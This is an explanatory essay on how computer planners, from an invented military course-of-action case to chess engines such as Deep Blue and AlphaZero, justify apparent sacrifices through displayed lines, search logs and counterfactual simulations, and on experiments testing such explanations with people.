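# Displayed lines and simulated alternatives as justification for a military planner's apparent sacrifices

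## What a planner can show a commander before a planned loss

An apparent sacrifice is a step in a plan that looks like a loss when it is chosen but should lead to a later gain that makes up for it. In chess, a player may let the opponent capture a valuable piece to reach a position worth more than the piece. The master Rudolf Spielmann separated sham sacrifices, where a forced sequence of moves soon makes up for the loss, from real ones, where nobody can calculate far enough to confirm the gain and the player has to trust a judgement of the position. Commanders make similar sacrifices when they leave a rear guard behind so that the main body can get away, or give up ground to gain a few days.

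Software can propose such bargains too. In computing, a planner is a program that predicts the results of several possible actions and recommends one. Military staffs call a candidate plan a course of action. *SCEPTER*, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, aims to produce machine-generated courses of action that are "novel and surprising", with trusted simulators and human reviewers checking the best few. If the recommended course of action includes a loss, the commander can see the loss immediately but the gain only in a prediction. The planner can display the sequence of events it predicts. It can also simulate the operation with and without the loss and display both results.

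### A battalion in a forward town

The following case is invented, numbers included. A brigade is falling back to a river with an enemy division of three regiments behind it. One of its battalions, 600 soldiers, holds a town on the enemy's side of the river, astride the only paved road. A reserve brigade is three days away. The planner advises leaving the battalion in the town. Its simulator gives a 71% chance of holding the river line for ten days if the battalion stays, and 45% under the best alternative it found, which is to bring the battalion back across the river on the first night. The commander sees this line:

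1. The battalion stays in the town. The rest of the brigade crosses the river, destroys the bridges and starts to dig in.
2. Two enemy regiments attack the town, and the third waits for the road to open.
3. The battalion holds until the evening of day 3. Behind the river the brigade finishes its trenches and minefields, and the reserve brigade arrives.
4. The town falls, at a cost of 500 of the 600 soldiers. The enemy division reaches the river on day 4 with one regiment fit to attack.
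5. Two brigades man the river line. The prediction stops here, with a score of 71%.

Next to the line stands the paired comparison.

| | Battalion stays | Battalion withdraws on the first night |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy reaches the river | Day 4 | End of day 2 |
| Trenches and minefields at that time | Finished | Half finished |
| Reserve brigade | Arrives before the enemy | Arrives after the enemy |
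| Own soldiers lost by day 4 | 500 | 120 |
| Enemy regiments fit to attack on day 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of holding the river line for ten days | 71% | 45% |

An officer judging the plan on the evening of day 3 would see about 500 soldiers and a town lost, with no enemy defeat in return. A blunder could have produced the same log. The main benefit of the battalion's sacrifice is that it prevented an assault on half-finished trenches, which is visible only by comparison with the other column. The eventual outcome will not show whether the decision was right either. By the planner's own figures, the river line falls 29 times in 100 with the sacrifice and holds 45 times in 100 without it, so the result of a single campaign can be misleading.

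### Where the line and the percentages come from

Every entry in the table depends on a simulator, which is the set of rules a planner uses to predict the results of an action. The rules may be written by people or learned from data. One rule might set how long a battalion in a town of this size can hold out against two regiments. The planner applies the rules to many combinations of moves and replies. All the moves, replies and resulting situations it examines form the search tree, which grows quickly. Ten options at each of five steps make 100,000 sequences, and the commander sees one or two of them.

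Every search stops before the end of the war, on day 4 in the battalion's case, and an evaluation function then scores the situation. The documentation of Stockfish, a leading chess program, describes such a score as a value that "is not precise but tries to be".

Many planners turn scores into a recommendation using minimax, choosing the action whose worst outcome across all the opponent's replies is best. Suppose the enemy has two replies to each option. If the battalion stays, the enemy can storm the town, which leaves the defender a 71% chance, or drive round it on farm tracks without heavy supplies, which leaves 78%. If the battalion withdraws, the enemy can follow immediately (45%) or pause to regroup (60%). The worst case is 71% for staying and 45% for withdrawing, so the planner recommends staying. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximizes min*ᵣ* V(*a*, *r*), where *r* ranges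 over the enemy's replies and V is the resulting score.

The same calculation explains why the line shows the enemy storming the town: of the two replies, that one is better for the enemy. The sequence of moves and replies that a search judges best for both sides is the principal variation, or simply the displayed line. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Principal variation* adds that chess programs expect these moves to follow on the board, precisely because they rate them best. (Chess engines reach their line by shortcuts that skip most of the tree.)

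Because war involves luck, a planner needs many simulated runs to support a percentage. A rollout is one run of a simulator forward from a given situation under stated choices, and a commander can learn little from just one. The manual of GNU Backgammon, a program for a game with dice, explains rollouts as a form of sampling. The program plays a position out against itself, say, 1,296 times. The share of those games won is an estimate of the share among all possible games, and the standard error measures how far off that estimate is likely to be.

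Suppose the battalion's planner runs 1,000 independent rollouts for each option, with both sides keeping to their chosen moves while weather, breakdowns and accuracy of fire vary. The average score on day 4 is 71% for one option and 45% for the other. The standard error of the difference is then at most √(0.71 × 0.29/1000 + 0.45 × 0.55/1000), or about 2 percentage points, so sampling chance is very unlikely to explain the 26-point gap. This standard error covers only chance variation inside the simulator.

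The runs in which the battalion withdraws are counterfactual rollouts, simulations that replace one choice, such as the sacrifice, with another to compare the outcomes. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, built a working version for a program that drives a simulated car on a motorway. Their method makes the program take a different action at a given moment, lets it drive normally for seven steps, and then shows both drives in one picture, where a red rectangle representing the counterfactual car moves away from the original. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts six works that compare a program's sequence of actions with a counterfactual one. Most of them compare the rewards, while some also compare which actions occur or the kinds of risk involved.

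The alternative in such a comparison is called the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what philosophy and psychology have found about explanation, takes the word from the philosopher Peter Lipton. On this account, people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than some foil, even if they don't name the foil. "Why leave the battalion there?" may mean "rather than withdraw it", "rather than leave one company" or "rather than send it help", and an answer to one may be useless for the others. Lipton also held that a sensible question needs a fact and a foil with largely the same history, so that the differences stand out. Counterfactual rollouts meet that condition because both sets of runs start from the same situation.

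### Five claims in one display

A commander who takes the display as a reason to leave 600 soldiers in the town accepts five claims with it:

1. Rules: the world will change as the simulator says.
2. Replies: the enemy will reply as shown, or in a way no worse for the commander's side.
3. Evaluation: the final situation is as good as its score.
4. Comparison: the alternative had its best play.
5. Record: the display shows the computation that actually chose the plan.

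Even if all five claims are true, the commander still has to judge whether 26 percentage points are worth 380 more soldiers.

Validation tests the rules claim by checking whether a simulator matches the part of the world that its users want to predict. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (US Department of Defense [DoD], 2024) distinguishes this from verification, which checks whether the software matches its developers' description and specifications. Under the instruction, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on how a simulation represents foreign forces, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for terrain, and each service validates the representation of its own forces. These organizations compare the simulation with a referent, the instruction's term for a codified body of knowledge about the thing being simulated. For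 the battalion, the referent might be a collection of past sieges and exercise results.

DoD accredits a simulation only for a specific intended use, so a staff officer can check whether the accreditation covers a decision like this one or only, say, a choice between two types of vehicle. The staff can check some rules without an agency. The brigade's chief engineer, for example, knows how many metres of trench his companies dig in a day and can compare that figure with step 3 without understanding the software.

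Simulators learned from data need a further test because the commander relies more on the difference between two futures than on either future alone. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* that a learned model can predict plausible futures and still fail to distinguish actions with different consequences. They measure this by running alternative actions forward from the same history and checking whether the model's internal predictions are further apart when the true outcomes differ. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two simulated tasks, pushing a partly hidden object and finding a way through a maze of look-alike corridors, five existing kinds of model scored between 0.58 and 0.71, and the model they trained for the purpose scored 0.84 and 0.86. The test requires the true outcome of each action,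 which Zhou and Zhang could read from the simulated environment but an army would have to get from exercises or history.

Checking the replies requires people who know the enemy. Intelligence officers can compare step 2 with the enemy's doctrine, recent conduct and supplies. A red team (staff who play the enemy) can also enter its own replies into the simulator. The claim holds even if the enemy does not storm the town, as long as no other reply pushes the defender's chance below 71%. A single reply that did so, perhaps a night crossing upstream, would refute it. Validating the enemy's forces is a separate check of whether the enemy could carry out a reply it had chosen.

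Analysts could check the planner's evaluation statistically by tying its scores to results, as Stockfish does in chess. A Stockfish advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, based on games the engine played against itself at a fixed speed. For the battalion's planner, analysts could collect many situations that it scored near 71% and count how often the defender held out for ten days, in a more detailed simulator or in exercises. The result would apply to opponents and conditions like those in the sample. According to GNU Backgammon's manual, rollouts that stop early are better for telling which of two moves is stronger than for estimating a player's exact chance of winning. Similarly, an error that raises both of the planner's scores equally does not change the 26-point gap between them. But the day-4 situations in the two columns differ a good deal, so analysts would have to find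 out how much of the error they share.

A commander can probe the comparison claim more directly than the others, by naming another foil. Amitai and colleagues use the program's second-best action by default, assuming it is the most likely alternative, but their method also lets the user pick one. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) argues that users must be able to ask "why A rather than B?", and that the answer usually requires a new plan that contains B and leaves out A. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) lists which actions stayed, disappeared or were added, along with the difference in cost, and checks the new plan against the original model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that users can ask further questions after each answer. The battalion's commander might ask for a plan with a withdrawal on the second night, or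 one with a single company in the town.

The planner must name the alternative to the planned loss (the foil) and also search for the best way to carry it out. An analyst needs the search log to see how many situations the planner examined under each option. Search effort is limited. For example, Stockfish's user guidance recommends requesting one line at a time, because requesting several takes computing resources away from finding the best move.

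Nobody can tell by looking at the display whether it records how the planner reached its decision. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes an account of how a decision came about from a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is good and may leave out the process behind it. A program could write a persuasive line for a plan that another program had chosen, and the line might even be correct about the enemy and the river. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) worked with a game-playing program that chooses its moves by searching a tree. Their interface displays that same tree, showing the principal variation first and other branches on request. They call the tree "a sound certificate of the decision", and add that a person can examine single steps in it even when the whole is too large to understand.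 To check the decision about the battalion, the engineers who maintain the planner would need the saved tree, the software version, the input data and the random numbers from the original run. They could then repeat the search and see whether leaving the battalion in the town still ranks first, and whether the 71% on the commander's screen comes from the scores on day 4.

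## Chess engines and the line they display

In chess, one of the five claims is not in dispute. A chess program simulates moves by applying the rules of the game, so the board changes exactly as the program predicts. The claims about replies, evaluation, comparison and record remain open, but programmers have worked on chess for so long that they can state quite precisely how far a displayed line supports each of them.

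### How a search builds its line

The minimax calculation for the battalion scored four endings, but a search can reach the same recommendation by scoring three. Suppose the planner examines staying first and finds a worst case of 71%. It then examines withdrawing and gets 45% if the enemy follows immediately. The worst case for withdrawing is therefore at most 45%, so the planner can recommend staying without scoring the enemy's other reply.

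This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score that the planner's side can already secure, which is 71% here. Beta is the lowest score that the opponent can already hold that side to. The search drops a branch once its result is certain to fall outside these limits, because the branch can no longer change the decision.

The search produces the principal variation as a by-product. The Chessprogramming wiki gives a short routine for collecting it that the programmer Bruce Moreland described. The routine calls itself for each move it tries, one level deeper. At the deepest level it returns the evaluation function's score and an empty line. One level up, whenever a move beats the best score so far, the routine records that move, followed by the line returned from below. It therefore builds the line from the last move to the first. For the battalion, it would first record "the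 enemy storms the town" and then put "the battalion stays" in front.

Pruning also affects the paired comparison. If the planner had examined the enemy's pause to regroup before examining the immediate pursuit, it would have found 60%, which is already below 71%, and stopped. It would then have recorded "at most 60%" for withdrawing, although the true worst case is 45%. Alpha-beta search only has to establish that the alternative is worse. An exact score for the alternative requires a search with wider limits, which is why asking an engine for several lines takes more computation. An analyst who sees a precise percentage beside a rejected option should check whether it is an exact score or only an upper limit.

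### Ten moves from a hundred million positions

In 1975 the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the smallest number of final positions that alpha-beta must examine. If every position offers *b* moves and the search goes *d* half-moves deep (a half-move is one move by one side), the minimum is

*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1

where the first pair of brackets means rounding up and the second rounding down. The battalion's case has two moves per position and two half-moves, which gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, as above. A chess position offers about 35 moves. For ten half-moves the minimum is 35⁵ + 35⁵ − 1, or 105,043,749 positions, out of some 2.8 million billion in the full tree. The display shows ten moves.

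The two large terms correspond to two halves of a proof. One half shows that White can get at least a certain score. It needs one good White move in each position but must cover every Black reply, which leads to 35⁵ endings. The other half shows that Black can hold White to that score. It needs one good Black reply to every White move, which leads to another 35⁵ endings. The two sets share only the last position of the principal variation, the line in which both sides play their best moves. The formula subtracts 1 to avoid counting that position twice.

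A person checking one position per second without stopping would need more than three years to check a hundred million positions. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) gives IBM's figure of about 200 million positions a second for its chess machine Deep Blue, which could have covered the same number in about half a second. A reader can refute a line by finding one stronger reply for the opponent, but confirming the line requires checking all the other positions too.

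The minimum applies only if the search always tries the best move first. Engines come close by starting with the line from the previous, shallower search. Most also skip moves that look weak, which lets them search much deeper but leaves gaps in the proof.

### Why lines stop early and change with depth

Later moves in a line have less search behind them than earlier ones. In a search of ten half-moves, the program has searched nine half-moves past the first move and only one past the ninth. If the ninth move loses a piece two half-moves later, the search does not reach the loss. This does little harm in a game, because the program searches again before every move. But a commander who has already left the battalion behind cannot undo that decision when a later step turns out badly.

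The printed line may also be shorter than the search. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so engines keep scores they have already computed in a transposition table. When the search reaches a position with an exact stored score from a deep enough search, it can use that score and stop there, which leaves no later moves to copy into the line. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, this loses the path that led to the score. Many programs therefore ignore stored scores along the principal variation, and others, such as Glass, keep a separate table for it. Both remedies slow the search slightly. Without them, an officer who checks whether the last displayed situation deserves its 71% may be checking the wrong one, since the score belongs to a later situation.

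The length of a displayed line can differ greatly from the stated search depth, as two outputs of the engine Komodo 8 show. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reproduces a line of 16 half-moves from a search with a stated depth of 29 and 686 million positions. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) has a line of 53 half-moves from a search with a stated depth of 30. The second line is longer than the stated depth because the engine searches selectively and follows some sequences far beyond that depth.

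The 2014 article also reprints parts of Deep Blue's logs from its 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. At move 23 of the fourth game, the search to depth 10 produced a line of ten half-moves and a score of 0.65 pawns. Time ran out during the next, deeper search. The final log entry shows the same score with only one move.

The logs also record changes in Deep Blue's top-ranked move during a search. On its 16th move as Black in the third game, a different move ranked first after almost every increase in search depth.

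| Search depth | Leading move at the start | Leading move at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Rook to d8 (0.07) | Rook to e8 (0.11) |
| 7 | Rook to e8 (0.05) | Pawn to a5 (0.12) |
| 8 | Pawn to a5 (0.04) | King to h8 (0.09) |
| 9 | King to h8 (−0.01) | Time ran out |

Each time the search went one half-move deeper, the leading move's score fell, and at depths 7 and 8 another move overtook it. The grandmaster John Nunn complained that the machine could find no constructive plan. But all the scores were within 0.13 of a pawn of each other, and Komodo, 17 years later, rated the position after the king move as roughly equal. Someone who saw only the final line would not know that Deep Blue was choosing among nearly equal moves. A military planner could print the same history of leading options, which would show a commander whether the option of leaving the battalion had led from the start or had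 edged ahead in the last second.

### The most-visited line

Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the moves that have scored best so far, arrives at its line differently. The best-documented example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan (2019) describe how it works, with help from its developers. A neural network takes a position and returns the probability that each move will prove best, along with a score for the position. The search then adds one position to the tree at a time. Each of these steps is called a simulation, although AlphaZero does not use rollouts to the end of the game during play.

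At each position the search prefers moves that the network finds plausible, that have scored well and that it has seldom tried. In symbols, it takes the move with the largest value of

Q + *c* · P · √N / (1 + *n*)

Here Q is the move's average score so far, P its probability from the network, *n* the number of visits to the move, N the number of visits to the position and *c* a setting that controls how widely the search explores. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the choice of move comes to depend on the average score.

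Sadler and Regan illustrate the start of such a search with eight simulations from the opening position. Six of them begin with White's pawn to d4. Four of those six continue with Black's knight to f6, two of the four with White's pawn to c4, and one of the two with Black's pawn to e6. The displayed line follows the most-visited move at each step, so here it would be these four moves, which received six, four, two and one visits. A match search has far more visits, but their number also falls with each move along the line.

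The most-visited move can differ from the move with the best score. DeepMind supplied AlphaZero's search tree for its 30th move in a game against Stockfish, after it had searched only 64 positions. These are the four most-visited moves at that point.

| Move | Probability from the network | Share of the search | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop to d3 | 29.8% | 19.4% | 0.601 |
| Bishop to f3 | 18.8% | 13.4% | 0.645 |
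| Pawn to c6 | 16.2% | 10.4% | 0.773 |
| Pawn to d5 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 0.871 |

A display at that moment would have started with the bishop's move to d3, although its score ranked 17th among the 19 moves listed and the pawn move to d5 ranked first. Programs display the most-visited move because another move's high average from a few visits may be a fluke. If that average holds up, the search soon visits that move more, but until then the display lags behind the evidence.

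AlphaZero's score for the whole position was 0.657, which doesn't match the score of any single move because it is an average over everything the search had looked at, weighted by how much searching each part received. An engineer can trace the top score in an alpha-beta search to one final position, but an averaged score has no such source. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaZero's developers, counts this as a strength, since averaging evens out mistakes in the evaluation function. Averaging also dilutes real dangers, because one devastating reply by the opponent barely moves the score until the search has visited it many times.

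### When an unexpected reply does no harm

An opponent often departs from the displayed line, but under minimax this does not count against the plan. The line already shows the worst reply for the planner, so any other reply, such as driving round the town instead of storming it, must lead to a score at least as good for the planner. This holds only if the search covered every reply that matters, the scores are right, and the commander notices the enemy's actual move in time to answer it properly.

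Deep Blue's logs show both the surprise and a possible failure of the second condition. The machine predicted Kasparov's moves so that it could begin calculating while he was still thinking. In the third game it predicted that he would push a pawn to g4 on his 15th move, but he pushed another to b4. By itself, the wrong guess lost Deep Blue only its head start. But according to the analysis in Silver's 2014 article, Komodo scored the predicted move at 0.30 of a pawn in Deep Blue's favour and Kasparov's actual move as about level. If Komodo was right, Deep Blue had misjudged which move was best for Kasparov, and the surprise left it worse off than its displayed line would have.

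The guarantee no longer holds if the reply in the line is a forecast of what the enemy usually does. In the battalion's case, the enemy might also have a third reply, a night crossing upstream that would cut the defender's chance to 30%. Intelligence officers consider it out of character and give it a probability of 20%, leaving 80% for the assault on the town. Minimax now scores staying at 30% and recommends withdrawal, whose worst case is 45%. A planner that weighs replies by their likelihood scores staying at 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 30, or about 63%, and still recommends it, since withdrawal reaches only 60% even after the enemy's most helpful reply. Either method can be reasonable, but the second planner could display the same line as before, with the enemy storming the town, and the commander would have no sign that a different reply might be disastrous.

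The chance that a forecast line occurs in full also falls quickly as the line gets longer. If a line has five enemy replies, and each has an 80% chance of occurring once the earlier ones have occurred, the chance of seeing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In about two cases in three, the battalion's sacrifice is followed by events that the display does not show. The same may be true of a minimax line, but minimax guarantees a result at least as good on the branches not shown, provided its conditions hold. A staff officer therefore first needs to know whether the planner treats the displayed enemy moves as the worst for its own side or as the most likely.

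### Proved sacrifices and scored ones

Some chess sacrifices can be proved sound without an evaluation function. In the smothered mate, White places the queen right beside the black king, on a square that a white knight protects. The king cannot take the queen, and Black's only legal move is to capture it with a rook. The rook now occupies the king's last free square, and the knight moves in to give checkmate. The displayed line is a complete proof because Black never has a choice. Proving a longer forced mate requires a branch for each legal defence, but every branch ends in checkmate, so a patient beginner can check it.

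When a displayed line contains what Spielmann called a real sacrifice, the line ends in a score. One example is Komodo's line of 53 half-moves, which begins at move 24 of the fourth game between Deep Blue and Kasparov. Komodo, like Deep Blue, chose to advance a pawn to b4, in front of White's own king. Six moves into the line, White starts giving material away.

| Komodo's line | What happens |
|---|---|
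| 30.Nd4 Qxf2 | White's knight attacks a rook, and the black queen takes a pawn |
| 31.Rgg1 Ree8 32.Rgf1 Qxh4 | The rook retreats, and the queen, under attack, takes a second pawn |
| 33.Nxc6 Qxg4 | White's knight takes a pawn on a square where Black can capture it, and the queen takes a third pawn |
| 34.Rxf8 Rxf8 35.e6 bxc6 | The players exchange rooks, and Black captures the knight |
| 36.Qa6+ Kc7 37.Qa7+ Kc8 38.Qxb6 | White gives two checks and wins a knight in return |

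A club player could verify that White recovers the knight, because a player in check has few legal moves. However, White recovers only one of the three pawns in this passage and is left with three pawns against four. Komodo supports the whole sequence with a score of 0.13, close to equality, for a position at the end of a line that runs to move 50. Nunn thought the first move seriously weakened White's king. Deep Blue had scored that move at 0.56 based on a different line, in which Black's knight retreated to a6. Kasparov instead moved the knight to d7, as in Komodo's line, but departed from that line on his next move. The two engines recommended the same move but predicted different continuations, so their agreement gives little support to either line.

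The moves that follow a sacrifice sometimes show whether it was sound. *The Silicon Road to Chess Improvement* (Sadler, 2021) annotates a game from the 2020 engine championship in which Stockfish, playing White, gave up its queen for nothing on move 150 and had a new one seven moves later. Sadler, a grandmaster, explains that the opponent's pieces were so cramped that White had time to capture the pawn on h7 and advance its own pawn to the end of the board. An engine's line contains only the moves, whereas Sadler's explanation gives other players something to test, namely whether any black piece can get back in time.

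Other sacrifices bring their benefit gradually, not at one identifiable move. Sadler and Regan describe a game in which AlphaZero, as Black, let Stockfish take an advanced pawn that Sadler had counted among Black's best assets. In return, AlphaZero gained space and trapped the white king in a corner, and it won some 25 moves later. No search could have examined every reply that far ahead. AlphaZero based the decision on a score from its neural network, which had learned from 44 million games against itself. Nobody can reduce that network to simple rules. Grandmasters have since studied such play for ideas, but a network of this kind can also be badly wrong, as happened in Go.

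Tablebases are at the opposite extreme. They list every position with a small number of pieces, along with its result under perfect play. Programmers build them backwards from checkmate, marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. They then mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. They repeat this step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. A tablebase covers every reply and contains no estimates.

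In the early 1990s Lewis Stiller used this method on the ending of king, rook and knight against king and two knights. He found a position that the stronger side wins, but only by playing 243 moves to reach the decisive capture. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé, who went through endings of this kind, judged that a grandmaster would handle them no better than a beginner. Nobody can say what most of the 243 moves achieve. The claims about replies, evaluation and comparison are all true, but a human reader learns nothing from the line that would help in the next position.

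Even this proof depends on having the right rules. In tournament chess a player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stiller's calculation left out this rule, under which the same position is a draw.

### What Deep Blue's logs could settle

The dispute over the second game of the 1997 match concerned the record claim. Kasparov was playing Black, and before move 36 Deep Blue could have moved its queen to b6 and later won two pawns. The Independent reported at the time that grandmasters among the spectators predicted it would do so. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns (36.axb5) and then placed a bishop on e4, where it blocked the pawn advance that Kasparov needed for a counterattack. The decision resembled a sacrifice because Deep Blue passed up a visible gain for a benefit that most onlookers could not yet see. Nunn noted that most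 programs of the day readily took the pawns.

Kasparov lost that game. After the next one he suggested that human players might have been choosing moves for the machine. By Schaeffer and Plaat's account, he could not understand how it had found the bishop move and then, at the end of the same game, missed a simple draw that he could have forced. He had missed the draw too, and resigned. Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, had a technical explanation. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, against a normal three. During that time its principal variation changed repeatedly, and the queen move that had led at first "failed low", meaning that its score dropped below the range in which the search expected it. The benefits of the bishop move were within the depth of the search. The drawing sequence lay a few half-moves beyond it. (Whether the final position really was a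 draw has remained contested. In a forum thread, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, players argue over it with newer engines, and one of them cites a later book in which Kasparov calls the position lost.)

Kasparov asked for printouts of the logs. According to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, IBM refused but later published them on the internet. In the comments below Silver's 2015 article, someone posting under the name of Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue's chess knowledge, wrote that the log showed every move Deep Blue played as its principal variation just before it made the move, and that Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match. Another reader replied that IBM could have added the moves before printing the logs. By this reasoning, only a demonstration on the original machine would be sufficient proof, and IBM had dismantled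 it.

If the logs are genuine, they answer Kasparov's question. To fabricate them, someone would have had to invent plausible scores and lines at every depth, including the many changes in the preferred move and the wrong predictions of his replies, and nobody has produced evidence that this happened. But a log is not enough to prove its own authenticity when the party under suspicion has kept it. The same problem would arise if only the contractor that built the battalion's planner held the saved search tree.

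Silver reports that Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8 all choose 36.axb5, so a computer can find the move by calculation. But these programs are much better than Deep Blue, so what they find in 2015 is weak evidence of what Deep Blue found in 1997.

Komodo's analysis corrected the comparison behind the move's fame. Nunn had rejected the queen move because Black gets counterplay if White then takes both pawns. The analysis showed that White could play the queen to b6 and then the bishop to e4, keeping a strong advantage. Komodo scored this line at 0.97 against Black's best defence and 36.axb5 at 0.84. Because the two scores come from different positions and depths, they do not show that the queen move was better, but they do show that commentators had compared Deep Blue's choice, followed by its best continuation, with an alternative followed by a poor one.

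A demonstration on the original machine would have settled less than the sceptics hoped, because Deep Blue ran on 32 linked processors with 512 chess chips, and parallel hardware can make the same search come out differently on different runs. Sadler and Regan report this effect for AlphaZero in match play. Failing to repeat 36.axb5 would therefore have proved nothing, and repeating it would have shown only that the machine could play the move. The forum post *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch* proposes a better remedy: write readable logs and show them on a screen during the game. Outsiders would then have had a copy of the reasoning behind move 36 before anyone knew that it would matter.

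## Experiments in which people were shown a planner's lines and alternatives

A readable log published during the game would be useful only if it helped readers judge the moves more accurately. A commander would want such a display to help them accept sound sacrifices and reject unsound ones. Researchers have tested displayed lines and alternatives on people ranging from world chess champions to paid online volunteers, but most of the experiments measured something else, usually whether people could predict what the program would do.

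### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero's lines

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that human players do not use, and tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first compared the line AlphaZero chose with inferior lines from the same search tree, meaning those with a lower score or fewer visits.

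AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers, one list per layer. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the strength of the concept in that position. The method looks for weights that satisfy

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

at every step *t*, where *z*⁺ₜ is the list for the position at that step of the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ the list for the inferior line. It prefers solutions in which most weights are zero, to keep the concept simple.

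As an invented example, suppose the network produced only two numbers per position. Three positions on the chosen line give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (7, 2), and three on the inferior line give (4, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 4). The weights (1, 0) pass the test because 4 ≥ 4, 5 ≥ 3 and 7 ≥ 2. The weights (0, 1) fail at the first step because 1 < 2. The first number is therefore a candidate concept, and might measure, for example, how freely the pieces can move.

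The method reverses the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The battalion's sacrifice would be such a plan, since its main benefit is preventing an assault. According to the 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the researchers also discard pairs of lines with similar scores and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary. They add inferior lines that branch off later in the chosen line, so that fewer weights fit by accident.

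The researchers used 17,184 positions to compare AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways in two late layers of the network, so the researchers searched those layers for concepts. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and examples of it helped another program improve faster in similar positions.

All of this uses AlphaZero's ratings without checking them. The weights describe what distinguishes lines AlphaZero rates highly from lines it rates lower, so if a rating is wrong, the method can extract a clear, teachable concept from the mistake.

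### The queen move to c1

In one of the positions, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (37.Rxh5). AlphaZero instead plays 37.Qc1, starting a plan to regroup White's pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues explain that this looks wrong because it takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to prepare. Yet they report that this plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

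With 37.Qc1, White gives up time and an attack, much as a commander might break off a promising assault to move troops to another flank. The preprint also has an example of a queen sacrifice. Most players would naturally compare 37.Qc1 with 37.Rxh5. AlphaZero's line after 37.Qc1 shows them where the pieces are going, and they can look for a way for Black to use the extra time. But the line contains no evidence about 37.Rxh5 or White's other options, so they cannot tell from it whether 37.Qc1 is the only good plan.

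### What the four scores measured

The grandmasters first solved a set of positions without help. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Additional positions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
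| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the fourth grandmaster solved only one more position than before. All four saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there is no comparison group to show how much they would have improved from practice alone or from an easier second set. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary.

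A larger study of the same design would not solve the commander's problem, because it would still measure agreement with AlphaZero. A grandmaster who understood the concept and one who had only picked up AlphaZero's habits could get the same score. The researchers also filtered out positions in which AlphaZero's evaluation was unreliable. This makes sense when choosing teaching material, but it removes the cases in which grandmasters should disagree with AlphaZero. The researchers could test whether grandmasters do so by adding endgame positions in which a tablebase proves AlphaZero's move wrong. If the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's wrong move more often after the lessons, they would have learned more about trusting AlphaZero than about judging its plans.

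The experiment shows that an expert can learn an unfamiliar idea from a displayed line. Its subjects were among the strongest players in the world and had spent their lives studying positions like these. Other researchers have tested people without that background.

### Two drives side by side

Two experiments tested the motorway program of Amitai and colleagues, which shows a simulated car's chosen drive together with a counterfactual one. The car earned points for changing lanes, speed and staying in the right-hand lane, and lost points for collisions. The researchers trained three versions of the car with different priorities. One, for example, received 8 points for the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Participants watched each version in four situations and had to work out which rewards had more weight in its training.

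The first experiment assigned each person to one of four displays: the two drives, bars showing how much each kind of reward contributed to the value the program expected from its action, both the drives and the bars, or only the car's own drive. The analysis covered 115 people. In the second experiment, everyone used the first three displays, which were the explanatory ones, and the analysis covered 49 people.

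| Display | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment | Satisfaction, first experiment (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's own drive only | 0.31 | not tested | 5.4 |
| Chosen and second-best drives | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.9 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 |
| Both drives and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 |

The combination did significantly better than either part alone. The drives show the results of each action, and the bars show how the program values them. For the battalion, the equivalent of the bars would be a breakdown of the 71%. This might show that the score depends only on the river line and gives no weight to the 380 additional casualties.

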